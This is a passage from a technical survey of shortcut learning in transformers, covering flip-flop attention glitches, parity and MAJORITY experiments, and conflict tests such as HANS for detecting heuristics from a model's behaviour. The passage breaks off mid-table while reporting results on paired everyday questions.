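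The researchers had chosen this weighting to prevent a different shortcut. With simpler sampling, models could solve the task without tracking variables, for example by picking the value of the longest chain. The weighting created several long chains, which made that rule unreliable, but it also made the first line a better guess.

The plateau lasted about 12,800 steps, or nearly two passes through the training data. This is likely because following a chain requires several heads in different layers to work together, so the gradient on each head is weak until the others work. Too few errors can't explain the plateau, since at 56 per cent accuracy the model would have made about 360,000 in that time.

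### What remains of the early heuristic

Wu, Geiger and Millière used activation patching to find out what had happened to the line rules. They changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain, then copied activations from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. If the model gave the new digit, those activations carried the answer.

When the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually moved the digit straight to the last token instead of along the chain. Patching that one place changed the answer more than 80 per cent of the time throughout training. The line-2 rule disappeared after the early phase. For answers on later lines, heads in the middle and upper layers moved the digit along the chain. The researchers could trace the signal only partway along the four-step chains, so their account of the general mechanism is incomplete there.

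The researchers conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the line-1 rule and overrides it only when necessary. In the usual account of grokking, a sudden late improvement on test data, a model instead discards its early heuristics.

The surviving rule causes errors outside the training distribution. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the final model remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model also handled chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was on a later line, but did worse on long chains that started on line 1.

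The programs that were easiest in training therefore became the hardest when their length changed. Gradient starvation may explain this, although Wu, Geiger and Millière didn't test it. Once the line-1 rule answered those programs correctly, they would have provided little gradient for teaching the general mechanism to handle them. Training removed the early shortcut's errors on training programs, but not the errors it would make at other lengths.

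Other retrieval models also come to depend on whatever helped them early in training. The models in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) had a built-in preference for certain positions, with an adjustable strength. This preference helped the retrieval mechanism form. Models that could set the strength freely learned to look up associations accurately, but failed when the researchers set it to zero. Neither more training at zero nor switching the preference off abruptly during training fully fixed this. Reducing the preference gradually produced models that worked without it.

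### When the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time

The line rules failed on nearly half of the programs, so the model still had many errors to learn from. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, tested a more reliable shortcut. Their transformers had to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In one version, the answer matched the parity of the largest number in 50, 70 or 90 per cent of training examples. At 50 per cent, this cue is useless. The table shows how many of 30 runs got all 2,048 conflict cases right at some point in training.

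| Model | Cue right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

Most of the two-layer, two-head models moved past a shortcut with a coverage of 0.9. They learned the cue first, when their accuracy on conflict cases was close to zero, and learned the sum a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes later. The count was the same, 23 of 30, when the cue was the parity of the first number, a positional shortcut. The one-layer, one-head models never got more than 3 per cent of the conflict cases right in 15,000 passes.

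Chou and Hoang suggest that a reliable shortcut helps the larger models. Once the model answers most examples confidently, those examples contribute little gradient, so the conflict cases dominate the gradient and can train the second layer. In the two-head, two-layer models, the average gradient from conflict cases ended up about 17 times as large as from the other examples. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

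A model can stay trapped even when the conflict cases produce a large gradient. In the trapped one-layer, one-head models, this gradient was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples and pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. This is expected in a model that has stopped changing, because the two gradients should cancel. If 90 per cent of examples push one way and 10 per cent push the other way nine times as hard, the total is zero. When the simple rule fits 70 per cent of examples, the ratio needed is 2.3, and Chou and Hoang measured 2.4. To escape, a model needs parameters that can improve performance on the conflict cases without reducing it on the other examples.

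The poor results with an uninformative cue don't show that shortcuts generally help, because the two-head, two-layer models learned the sum in all ten runs without a useful cue when the numbers were below 11 instead of 20. Extra layers don't always help either. On a harder version that used remainders after division by three, a one-layer model escaped the largest-number cue in 15 of 30 runs, while no two-layer model did so in more than eight. An escape can also be temporary. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-head, two-layer runs solved every conflict case at some point, but 15 of them later fell back to near the shortcut.

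### A different solution to MAJORITY

A model may also settle on an unexpected rule that isn't a shortcut. In MAJORITY, the task on which Adam did much better than plain stochastic gradient descent, the model must decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. A known hand-built solution attends equally to every token and checks whether the average is above one half. Elimadi, in *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, trained a one-layer, one-head model on strings of odd length to see whether it would find this solution. None of the ten runs found it, and in all of them each token attended about three times as much to tokens of its own kind as to the others.

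This solution is also correct. The model has no position information, so its output can depend only on the share of 1s in the string. With this attention pattern, the output rises steadily with that share. Near one half, it rises about 25 per cent faster than with equal attention. This makes close cases easier to separate, which may be why training reaches this solution.

Elimadi also found that ties in the training data caused errors. A string with as many 1s as 0s has no majority, and the training data labelled such strings 0. The table gives the average accuracy on strings of length 100.

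| Training strings | Share of ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Odd length | 0% | 95.5% |
| Even length, no ties, equal numbers of each answer | 0% | 95.8% |
| Even length, no ties, unequal numbers of each answer | 0% | 95.8% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | 70.9% |
| Even length, equal numbers of each answer | 30% | 54.5% |

The highest scores look imperfect, although the same kind of model scored 100 per cent on strings of length 301. Ties would explain the difference, since about 8 per cent of random strings of length 100 are tied and a string of length 301 can't be. A model that is right on every untied string and gives all ties the same answer would score either 92 or 100 per cent, depending on that answer, and the average of those two scores is 96.

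Elimadi attributes the errors to conflicting gradients, which stop the model from learning to attend to tokens of the same kind. However, the study's plot of attention scores shows that softmax models trained on even lengths attend this way too. Another explanation is that the ties move the cut-off, the share of ones above which the model answers 1. Ties making up 22 per cent of the strings is consistent with random strings of length 12. With ties labelled 0, any cut-off between 6/12 and 7/12 fits every training string. A model that puts the cut-off in the middle, at 54 per cent, will wrongly answer 0 for strings of length 100 that contain 51 to 54 ones. Its accuracy would be 72 per cent, close to the 70.9 per cent that Elimadi measured. Like the trained models, it would also get worse on longer strings, because more of them have a share of ones just above one half.

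On this account, "at least 54 per cent are 1s" is a full-fit shortcut. Without ties, the middle of the range that fits the data is exactly one half, so the model happens to learn the right cut-off. The account doesn't fully explain the 54.5 per cent in the last row, which is about what a model would score by always answering 0.

The experiments used 1,000 training strings, ten runs per condition and a model without feedforward layers or position information, so they don't show how much ties would matter in a larger model. They also include no case where the model learns a shortcut early in training and later drops it. But they show that a small set of inputs whose answer is set by convention can change which rules fit the data, even if the designer considers those inputs outside the task.

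### What an escape requires

Training can move past a shortcut only if another rule would lower the loss. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose that a learner should adopt a more complex rule when the total improvement in fit across all training examples outweighs the added length of the rule's description. In their experiments, neural networks moved from simple cues to complex features in the way this theory predicts.

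At a coverage of 0.95, the avoidable loss calculated earlier is 0.20 per example. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more units to describe, measured on the same scale as the loss, the loss it avoids makes up for the longer description after 5,000 examples. At a coverage of 0.99, the avoidable loss is 0.056, and this takes about 18,000 examples. At a coverage of 1, there is no avoidable loss, so no amount of data from the same distribution is enough.

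Training moves past a simple rule only if the gradient from the avoidable loss reaches parameters that can use it. Chou and Hoang's one-layer models still failed on 10 per cent of their training examples, but the opposing gradients cancelled. In the earlier lookup task, padding caused a different problem by taking attention weight from the right token.

Even when the gradient can lead a model to the intended rule, learning that rule can take many steps. If Wu, Geiger and Millière had stopped training after 14,000 steps, their model would have seemed stuck on the first lines of the program, although its accuracy was about to rise. But more training doesn't always favour the intended rule. In the Markov-chain models, memorisation could later replace the induction head.

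When a shortcut fits every training example, each example's gradient approaches zero as the model becomes more confident. Weight decay still acts, but it favours whichever rule needs smaller weights, which may well be the shortcut. The training data can therefore influence which rule the model settles on mainly while the rules are still forming, as the varied gaps did in trigger copying.

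## Rules that fail only on rare inputs

A rule can have coverage so close to 1 that it almost never fails on a training input. The best-studied example is the flip-flop task, in which a model has to remember one bit. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a test for language models.

### Remembering one bit

An input is a list of instructions, each followed by a bit. A write (w) stores its bit, an ignore (i) changes nothing, and after a read (r) the model must output the bit stored last. For example:

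w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r

The first write stores 1, and the ignore after it leaves the 1 in place. The second write replaces it with 0. The 1s that come with the last two ignores don't count, so the answer is 0. Copying the most recent bit, the first stored bit or the most common bit would give 1.

In the training data of Liu and colleagues, each sequence has 512 tokens, or 256 instructions with their bits. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. Each instruction in between has a 0.8 probability of being an ignore, 0.1 of being a write and 0.1 of being a read. The probability that 100 of these instructions in a row include no write is therefore 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If the probability of an ignore is 0.98 and that of a write is 0.01, the figure is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

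Earlier reads make the task easier because the correct bit follows each one in the input, and the model can copy it. The hard case is therefore 100 ignores in a row. The probability of this is 0.13 when 98 per cent of instructions are ignores, but only 2 × 10^−10 in the training data. A training run included about 4.2 million reads, so almost certainly none of them followed 100 straight ignores.

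### Occasional errors

Liu and colleagues tested their models on two kinds of unusual sequence. Sparse sequences had 98 per cent ignores and contained 353,875 reads. Dense sequences had 10 per cent ignores, with the rest split between writes and reads, and contained 345,781 reads. They trained the baseline, a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters, 500 times. Altogether they trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, data and settings.

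On new sequences like those in training, almost every model answered all 26,508 reads correctly. On sparse and dense sequences, most models made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate varied widely between runs. It also rose and fell between checkpoints of a single run, while performance on sequences like those in training stayed flat. Changing either the starting weights or the order of the training data changed the result.

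A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters made no errors in any of 100 runs. It trained for 500 steps, while the transformers trained for 10,000. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size state forward.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve the task. The first layer marks the bit that follows a write, and the second reads the latest marked position. The second step is awkward for softmax attention because the required range of scores grows with sequence length, as it did for finding the last real token in the padding example.

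### Reliance on recent tokens

The six-layer models' errors do not fit well with a rule that looks only at the most recent tokens and guesses when they contain no write or read. Such a rule would produce errors on sparse sequences, where the gaps are long, but almost none on dense sequences, and the models failed on those too. They were also right on most very long gaps, where the rule could only guess.

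The explanation fits one-layer models much better. *PaTH Attention* (2025) tested several kinds of attention in models with one layer and two heads. RoPE, the position encoding in many current language models, rotates queries and keys so that their score depends on the distance between them. Stick-breaking attention gives recent matches priority over older ones, and the Forgetting Transformer lowers the scores of older tokens by amounts that depend on the text. PaTH lets each token between a key and the query transform the key. The table gives the error rates.

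| Attention | Training kind | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

Suppose a model looks back nine instructions and guesses if it finds only ignores. If 80 per cent of instructions are ignores, it would have to guess on 0.8^9, or 13.4 per cent, of reads and would be wrong on half of those, or 6.7 per cent of all reads. It would be wrong on 41.7 per cent of reads in sparse sequences and almost never in dense ones. These error rates are close to the RoPE model's, although other rules might produce similar ones.

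### Attention dilution

Attention dilution occurs when many irrelevant positions together take weight from the right one. If the right position's score is 8 higher than every other, its weight is 0.85 in a sequence of 512 tokens but 0.37 in a sequence of 5,120. If the scores are bounded, the largest weight approaches zero as the sequence grows. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes one remedy, which scales up the queries with the logarithm of the length so that the gap between scores also grows.

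Length can't explain why Liu and colleagues' training and test results differ, because all their main sequences had 512 tokens. Sparse sequences contain only about a fifth more ignores than training sequences, and a model can learn to write nothing when it reads an ignore. Dilution is a more plausible cause of the errors on dense sequences, which average about 115 writes, compared with 26 in training.

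Suppose the latest write has an attention score 3 higher than each earlier write, and only writes affect the output. The latest write counts about 20 times as much as any other, so the model gives the wrong bit only if earlier writes of the opposite bit outnumber earlier writes of the same bit by more than 20. With 26 writes, this error happens about once in 100,000 reads, so a test on 26,508 reads would probably not include one. With 115 writes, it happens about once in 40 reads.

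Liu and colleagues found that attention in their ordinary trained models was diffuse, and that training it to be sharper reduced errors. Both findings support dilution as one cause of the errors, but some errors remained when attention was sharp.

### Confident attention to the wrong write

A head can also put nearly all its weight on the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analysed this in a one-layer model on a simpler version of the task, where each token means "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". The model represents position as a number that rises steadily along the sequence, so the attention score includes a constant times the product of the query's and key's positions.

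If the constant is positive, this term eventually favours the most recent tokens, even when the only write is at the start. If it is negative, the term eventually favours an early write over a later one. The head can find the correct write at every length only if the constant is exactly zero, and training on sequences of limited length doesn't require it to be zero.

Trained one-layer models made both kinds of error. One model, trained on sequences of 500 tokens, received a write followed by 800 tokens that did nothing. It attended to the write at first, but later in the sequence its attention drifted to the recent tokens. Another model, trained to have sharp attention, focused on an initial write when it should have read a later one. This error was more common when half of the training tokens did nothing than when 90 per cent did. These examples show that the mechanism exists, but not how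 many of the six-layer models' errors it causes.

### Shortcut or unreliable execution

With only two possible answers, a wrong answer is always the other bit, so only the pattern of which inputs fail can help identify the rule a model follows. In the six-layer baseline, the wrong answers came after gaps of many different lengths, and the error rate changed from one checkpoint to the next. No known simple rule predicts the errors. The most plausible explanation is that these models follow roughly the intended rule but carry it out unreliably.

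The one-layer failures are closer to shortcuts, because they follow rules that someone can state in advance and use to predict where the errors will be. Two such rules are "look back nine instructions, otherwise guess" and "after a long enough gap, read the most recent token". Dilution can also produce a shortcut in this sense. The head in the worked example takes a vote in which the latest write has 20 votes, and its conflict cases follow exactly from that rule. Whether a glitch counts as a shortcut therefore depends on its mechanism, which researchers have not established for most errors in the larger models.

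Accuracy below chance is better evidence of a wrong rule, because unreliable attention alone would push accuracy towards 50 per cent. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) added an instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit before it. A two-layer Mamba-2, a recent recurrent model, got 98.55 per cent of ordinary sequences entirely right, but only 41.1 per cent of sequences with 11 writes followed by ten undos.

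Zhou concludes that the model learned to invert the current bit instead of restoring the old one. However, ten inversions would return the last bit written. If the bits are random, inversion alone would therefore be right about half the time, whenever the last bit matches the first. In Zhou's causal test, 38 per cent of the stress-test sequences that the model got right showed signs of inversion. The model probably follows a wrong rule, but these results don't fully identify that rule.

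### Remedies

Training on rare sequences worked best. Liu and colleagues trained the baseline on equal shares of sparse, dense and more typical sequences. Errors fell sharply on all three kinds, and the tests found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. Unlike varying the gaps in trigger copying, this remedy requires the designer to know which inputs are missing.

Extending ordinary training helped much less. Training for three or ten times as many steps, with or without new data, reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones. Larger models were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones, from 46,000 to 101 million parameters.

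Dropout randomly sets some numbers in the network to zero during training, so the model can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Applying it to half the embedding entries reduced errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold. Fixed position encodings helped most on dense sequences but had no clear benefit on sparse ones.

Attention sharpening adds a loss term that penalises heads for spreading their attention widely, and it reduced errors about tenfold. Because it rewards concentrated attention regardless of position, it can also make a head settle on the wrong write. Among models trained without rare data, Liu and colleagues got the best results by combining sharpening, dropout and a suitable position encoding, but these models still made errors.

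### The First-After-Last head

Another approach is to build the lookup into the architecture. Akle Serrano and Ginsburg, in *First-After-Last Attention Head Improves OOD Algorithmic Generalization*, replace softmax in one kind of head with a fixed procedure. The head takes the dot product of the query with every earlier key and finds the most recent position where the result is positive. It then returns the value at the next position, multiplied by that dot product. If no result is positive, it returns zero.

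This suits the flip-flop task well. The head only has to learn to match a read with earlier writes and reads, because the token after the latest match is the correct bit. Other positions can't dilute the result, and the head doesn't need a learned position score to favor the latest match.

Akle Serrano and Ginsburg trained six-layer models on sequences with 60 per cent ignores. An ordinary model with RoPE had an accuracy of 1.00 on new sequences of this kind, 0.50 on longer ones and 0.151 on sparse ones. The last figure is probably the share of whole sequences predicted correctly, because guessing single bits would give about 0.5. With the new head, accuracy was 1.00 in all three tests, and reads attended to the latest write or read, as intended.

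The same head helped models follow the links around a cycle of numbered nodes. On cycles eight times as long as those in training, it raised accuracy from 0.04 to 0.995. This task also requires finding a match and returning what comes next, so the result doesn't show whether the head helps with other kinds of problem.

### Other recent architectures

Results on newer designs depend heavily on the details. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026, a different Liu) proposes a mechanism that lets a later token suppress an earlier key, as a new write should suppress the old one. In one-layer models trained on data in which 80 per cent of the instructions were ignores, this mechanism, an LSTM, the Forgetting Transformer and Selective Attention, which also lets later tokens suppress earlier ones, each kept the flip-flop error rate at or below 1 per cent in all 15 runs. Softmax attention with RoPE and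 stick-breaking attention failed in all 15.

The Forgetting Transformer's success in the 2026 experiment seems to contradict its error rate of 8.3 per cent in *PaTH Attention*. One difference is that the 2026 experiment added RoPE, which the original design leaves out. Position information is useful in a single layer because the key of a bit doesn't yet contain the instruction before it. Many of these one-layer models also failed on ordinary sequences, so their results are better evidence of what one layer can learn than of how models handle rare inputs.

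Deeper models give a fairer comparison. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained four-layer models on flip-flop sequences of 32 to 64 tokens. Models with RoPE generalised poorly to sequences eight times the training length. Models with ALiBi, which lowers a position's score in proportion to its distance from the query, solved the task almost perfectly, whether writes were rare or common. However, the researchers reported the best of several runs and chose checkpoints by their performance on the longer sequences, so the results don't show how reliably training produces a model that generalises this well.

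Recurrent networks aren't always perfect either. Zhou trained Mamba-2 on standard flip-flop sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested it on sequences of 51 to 100. The one-layer model got 96.25 per cent of the test sequences entirely right, and the two-layer model got 99.05 per cent. *mGRADE* (2025) proves that another partly recurrent design can model the flip-flop language, but it doesn't prove that training will find the solution.

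### Missing data or the wrong architecture

Adding rare sequences to the training data removed most of the transformer's errors, so an ordinary transformer can learn a much more reliable rule when the training data require it. An LSTM trained on the original distribution made no errors, which shows that the original data were enough for a suitable architecture. Those data barely constrain the answers after very long gaps, so the model's answers there depend on its architecture.

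In this task, the architecture seems to matter more than whether training includes rare sequences. Even with rare sequences in training, 19 of the 25 transformers made errors, while the LSTM trained without them made none. This is probably because an LSTM applies the same update at every step, so to handle a gap of 100 ignores, it repeats a step that each training sequence contains about 200 times. A transformer compares the read with all earlier positions at once, so an unusual gap gives it a combination of distances and competing tokens that it hasn't seen.

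An LSTM differs from a transformer in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate which difference matters. The First-After-Last experiment is more specific because it changed the attention but kept the task and training distribution. It supports the view that the weakness lies in how softmax attention finds the latest match. But the experiment's designers chose the head to fit the task, so its success doesn't show that the head is better in general.

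Architectures that suit the flip-flop task can do worse elsewhere. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained language models whose heads read only the most recent key that matches the query exactly. The larger ones had about the same loss as softmax transformers with slightly more than half as many parameters. *First Passage Attention* also tested models on recalling the values paired with 16 different keys. Softmax attention with RoPE succeeded in all 15 runs, although it had failed in every flip-flop run. The LSTM and the paper's new attention mechanism failed in all 15 recall runs.

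## Detecting a shortcut from behaviour

The flip-flop models did almost perfectly on ordinary test sequences but made errors on unusual ones. An ordinary test can miss a shortcut because its examples come from the training distribution, where the shortcut usually works. Better behavioural tests use inputs on which the shortcut would fail, and they require only the model's answers or probabilities.

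### How many random examples a test needs

If a model fails on a share p of the inputs from the training distribution, the chance that n independent test examples include no failure is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, (1 − p)^n must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of inputs on which the model fails | Test examples needed |
|---|---|
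| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0 (full-fit shortcut) | no number is enough |

If a shortcut fails on a small fraction p of examples, a test needs about 3/p randomly drawn examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. A model that makes no errors on 1,000 examples could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, and its score doesn't measure how often it would fail on other distributions.

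The last row of the table describes the results of Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. They planted six different cues, and the models scored at least 99.7 per cent on new examples like those in training. When the cues no longer matched the answers, accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent.

A failure also doesn't show that a model is using a shortcut. A model whose shortcut fails on 5 per cent of inputs makes about three errors in 59 examples, but so does a model that makes random errors at the same rate.

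### Splitting the loss by subgroup

The average loss can hide a failure that affects only one kind of input. In the first padding task, where the model returns the last real token, the padding rule has a loss of 0.01 on shorter sequences and 3.2 on full-length ones, for an average of 0.17. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.84 on every sequence would have about the same average loss, but its top prediction would always be correct.

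Calculating the loss separately for each sequence length distinguishes the two models with far fewer examples, because a few full-length sequences are enough to show the problem. How best to split the results depends on the suspected rule. In the variable-lookup experiment, splitting accuracy by the line that held the answer showed that the model relied on the first lines.

Trying many splits can also produce false alarms. Suppose a model makes random errors on 5 per cent of inputs, and a researcher tests 50 examples at each of 20 lengths. There is a 54 per cent chance that at least one length will have an observed error rate of 12 per cent or more. A suspicious subgroup therefore needs a second test on new examples.

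### The conflict test

If a shortcut gives the right answer on every existing test example, splitting the test data into subgroups can't expose it, because no subgroup contains a failure. The researcher has to start with a suspected rule that is precise enough to predict an answer, and use it to build new inputs.

In the four-token task, the right answer is the token that followed the earlier copy of the last token. One possible shortcut is to copy the second token. To test for this shortcut, the researcher starts with a sequence on which the two rules agree, then edits it so that they disagree. A control edit changes the sequence by the same amount but leaves the rules in agreement.

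| Input | Edit | Right answer | Copy the second token | Copy the third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A | none | B | B | C |
| B A C A | swap the first two tokens | C | A | C |
| A C B A | swap the middle two tokens | C | C | B |

Both edits swap two neighbouring tokens and change the right answer from B to C, but only the first creates a conflict between the suspected rule and the right answer. If the model answers A after the first edit and C after the second, it is behaving as the suspected rule predicts. If it fails after both, the cause may be something else, such as general sensitivity to changes in the input. The researcher repeats the test with many letters and records whether each answer is right, matches the suspected rule's prediction, or is something else.

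The last column shows why the conflict case isn't enough by itself. A model that always copies the third token passes it but fails on the original sequence and the control.

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) applied this method to a retrieval task with a built-in full-fit shortcut. Each document is a list of statements that assign values to items. One item receives an old value several times and then a new value once, and the model has to give the new value. In every training document, the item's most recent value is also its rarest, so giving the rarest value is always right.

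To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang changed all but one copy of the old value into the new value. This kept the new value the most recent but made the old one the rarest. They then measured whether the edit shifted the model's probabilities towards the old value, as the rarity rule predicts. As a control, they changed the same number of tokens for an item the question wasn't about, which had almost no effect. This measure can detect partial reliance on rarity even when the model's answer stays the same.

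### Changing the padding

The same method works for the two padding tasks, although the numbers are again calculated rather than measured. In the first task, a sequence might contain 17 different letters, three fillers and the query. Deleting either the three fillers or the first three letters shortens the sequence by three and leaves the right answer unchanged. If the model uses the padding rule, the probability of the right answer stays at 0.99 after deleting the letters but falls to about 0.04 after deleting the fillers.

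The researcher should also vary the amount of padding while keeping the letters fixed. The padding rule works with one, three or ten fillers and fails only with none, so a test that only doubled or halved the padding would miss the problem. In their tests on language models, Himelstein and colleagues compared each unpadded prompt with seven padded versions.

In the second task, the right answer is NONE if the key is absent. For the conflict case, the researcher keeps the padding and queries a key that is present. A model using the shortcut outputs NONE. For the control, the researcher replaces an absent key in the query with another absent key, which changes one token but leaves NONE as the right answer.

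Removing the padding then helps show where NONE comes from. In the earlier example with ten positions, the probability of NONE falls from 0.95 to about 0.09 if the padding caused it, but stays near 0.95 if an output bias did.

Dependence on padding doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned a shortcut. A model that correctly uses padding as its default might also stop answering NONE when the padding is removed, but this would be a shortcut only if the task allowed unpadded inputs.

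### Error signatures

An error signature is a wrong answer that a suspected rule predicts, such as the pseudo-trigger error in trigger copying. A signature is stronger evidence than low accuracy, but how much stronger depends on the number of possible answers.

If the answer can be any of ten digits, a random wrong answer matches the suspected rule's prediction one time in nine (11 per cent). With one of the cues that Yang and colleagues planted, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers matched. With another, every wrong answer matched, but that task seems to have had only two possible answers, like the flip-flop task, so any wrong answer would match. The accuracy of 9.7 per cent on that task is more informative because it is far below chance.

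Yang and colleagues also trained a second type of model on the same problems but let it see only the part it was currently solving, which hid the cues. It scored between 86 and 99.7 per cent on the same conflict cases, so the new problems were not simply too hard.

### HANS: a conflict test for sentence meaning

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) made conflict tests well known in language research with HANS, a dataset for testing models that decide whether one sentence implies another. The models had trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The researchers suspected the models of using three rules, the broadest being that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Under this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly imply that the doctor paid the actor.

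Among the relevant training pairs, 2,158 supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. The contradicting pairs made up 0.07 per cent of the 392,702 training pairs. At the same rate, a test set of 9,815 pairs would contain six or seven such pairs, so a model could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which are counterexamples to one of the suspected rules. BERT, a pretrained transformer, scored 84 per cent on MNLI. It scored between 95 and 99 per cent on HANS pairs where the rules gave the right answer, but 16, 4 and 16 per cent for the three rules on pairs where they gave the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

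Online workers were right 75 per cent of the time when the second sentence followed from the first and 77 per cent when it didn't. The sentences were somewhat difficult, but that can't explain why BERT, unlike people, failed almost only in one of these two cases.

BERT's scores also varied among the examples that tested each rule. It got 39 per cent right on one kind of pair for which the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. It had probably learned some exceptions to the broad rule.

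When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored close to 100 per cent on HANS. But when they left out pairs in which a passive first sentence implied the second, BERT got all pairs of that kind wrong. It may have learned from the remaining examples that a passive first sentence never implies the second. A repaired model therefore needs tests on kinds of conflict that the repair didn't include.

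### Several runs and several checkpoints

A single trained model can give a misleading picture of a training method. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. On HANS pairs that swapped subject and object, they scored from 0 to 66 per cent.

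Liao and Liang found a similar spread in retrieval. They trained three models in each of 25 data settings, and all 75 reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. In one setting, the edit moved probabilities in the direction the rarity rule predicts on 10 per cent of documents in one run, 48 per cent in another and 98 per cent in the third. Each figure came from 400 documents, so sampling error was about 2.5 percentage points. Testing more documents would have made each figure more precise but would not have shown how much the models differed. Both rules give the same loss on every training document, so the training data do not favour either.

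The average over runs can also be misleading. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small models to determine whether an odd number of three neighbouring cells contained a 1, without ever giving them the answer for one of the eight possible patterns. Changing any one cell changes the right answer, so a model that copied the answer of the most similar pattern would get the missing one wrong.

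In one set of 60 runs, 47 learned the missing answer and 13 did not. The average accuracy on the missing pattern was 71.5 per cent, but most runs clearly succeeded or clearly failed. At that failure rate, a researcher who trained three models would have a 48 per cent chance of seeing no failures. It takes 13 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

The result also depends on when in training the model is tested. In one of Liao and Liang's runs, the edit moved probabilities as the rarity rule predicts on 34 per cent of documents at step 10,000 and 86 per cent at step 12,000, although accuracy was 100 per cent at both steps.

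Tests on models that haven't learned the task can mislead even more. Early in training, some of these models copied the value at a fixed distance from the end. With three equally likely distances, this works a third of the time, and the models' accuracy levelled off within 2 per cent of that limit. In 32 of the 75 runs, the model wasn't yet looking up values at all, but its last test before retrieval developed looked like clear evidence against the rarity rule. A separate check that the model can match a question to the right item should therefore come before the conflict test.

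### Tests on new lengths and ranges

Testing a model on longer or shorter inputs doesn't require a detailed guess about its rule, but the errors still have to be interpreted. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* used one-layer, one-head models that copied strings made from two letters, swapped one letter for the other, or reversed the strings. In one experiment, all training strings were 31 to 40 letters long.

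The models failed on strings longer than 40 letters in all three tasks. In copying and swapping, the letters they wrote were mostly correct, but the output ended too soon. In reversal, even the first letters were wrong. The usual accuracy measure would score both kinds of output as zero, but measuring wrong letters and wrong lengths separately shows that the models could still copy and swap.

The models often added too little padding to short results, possibly because two length rules conflicted. In training, "stop at 70 tokens" and "write between 30 and 39 fillers" both fit every example. A result of ten letters needs 60 fillers to reach 70 tokens, but the second rule produces an output of at most 49 tokens.

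Some outputs stopped after only 5 to 15 fillers, which neither rule predicts. These early stops became more common later in training, beginning with the shortest strings. Over the same period the models got better at copying short strings, so testing only the copied letters would have shown improvement.

Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Attend or Perish*, built a broader benchmark with six tasks that a program can extend to new lengths, value ranges and symbols. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model, on each task and tested it inside and outside the training range.

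| Task | Accuracy inside the training range | Accuracy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 95.8% | 53.8% |
| Add several numbers | 96.9% | 1.6% |
| Multiply two numbers | 86% | 0% |
| Recall bits from several flip-flop memories | 100% | 99.2% |
| Translate symbols using a given table | 100% | 0% |
| Continue a sequence of whole numbers | 100% | 65.7% |

The translation task is a form of retrieval, and accuracy on it fell from 100 to 0 per cent, so the first score was a poor guide to performance on other inputs. However, the scores probably count only fully correct outputs, so the model may still have translated many individual symbols correctly. The results also don't show whether the errors came from a positional rule, diffuse attention or stopping too early.

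Spiegel and colleagues also trained the same architecture from scratch. It scored only 5 per cent on string reversal inside the training range and zero outside it. The zero is not evidence of a shortcut, because the model hadn't learned the task.

### Current language models

In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. Many language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studied this kind of error with paired questions. In the car-wash pair, one question is about washing the car and the other is about buying a gift card there, for which walking is fine.

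Researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions and put them to ten models, using versions available in July 2026. In each pair, a small edit removed an unstated requirement and reversed the answer human raters preferred. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action the requirement called for.

| Respondent | When the requirement applied | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
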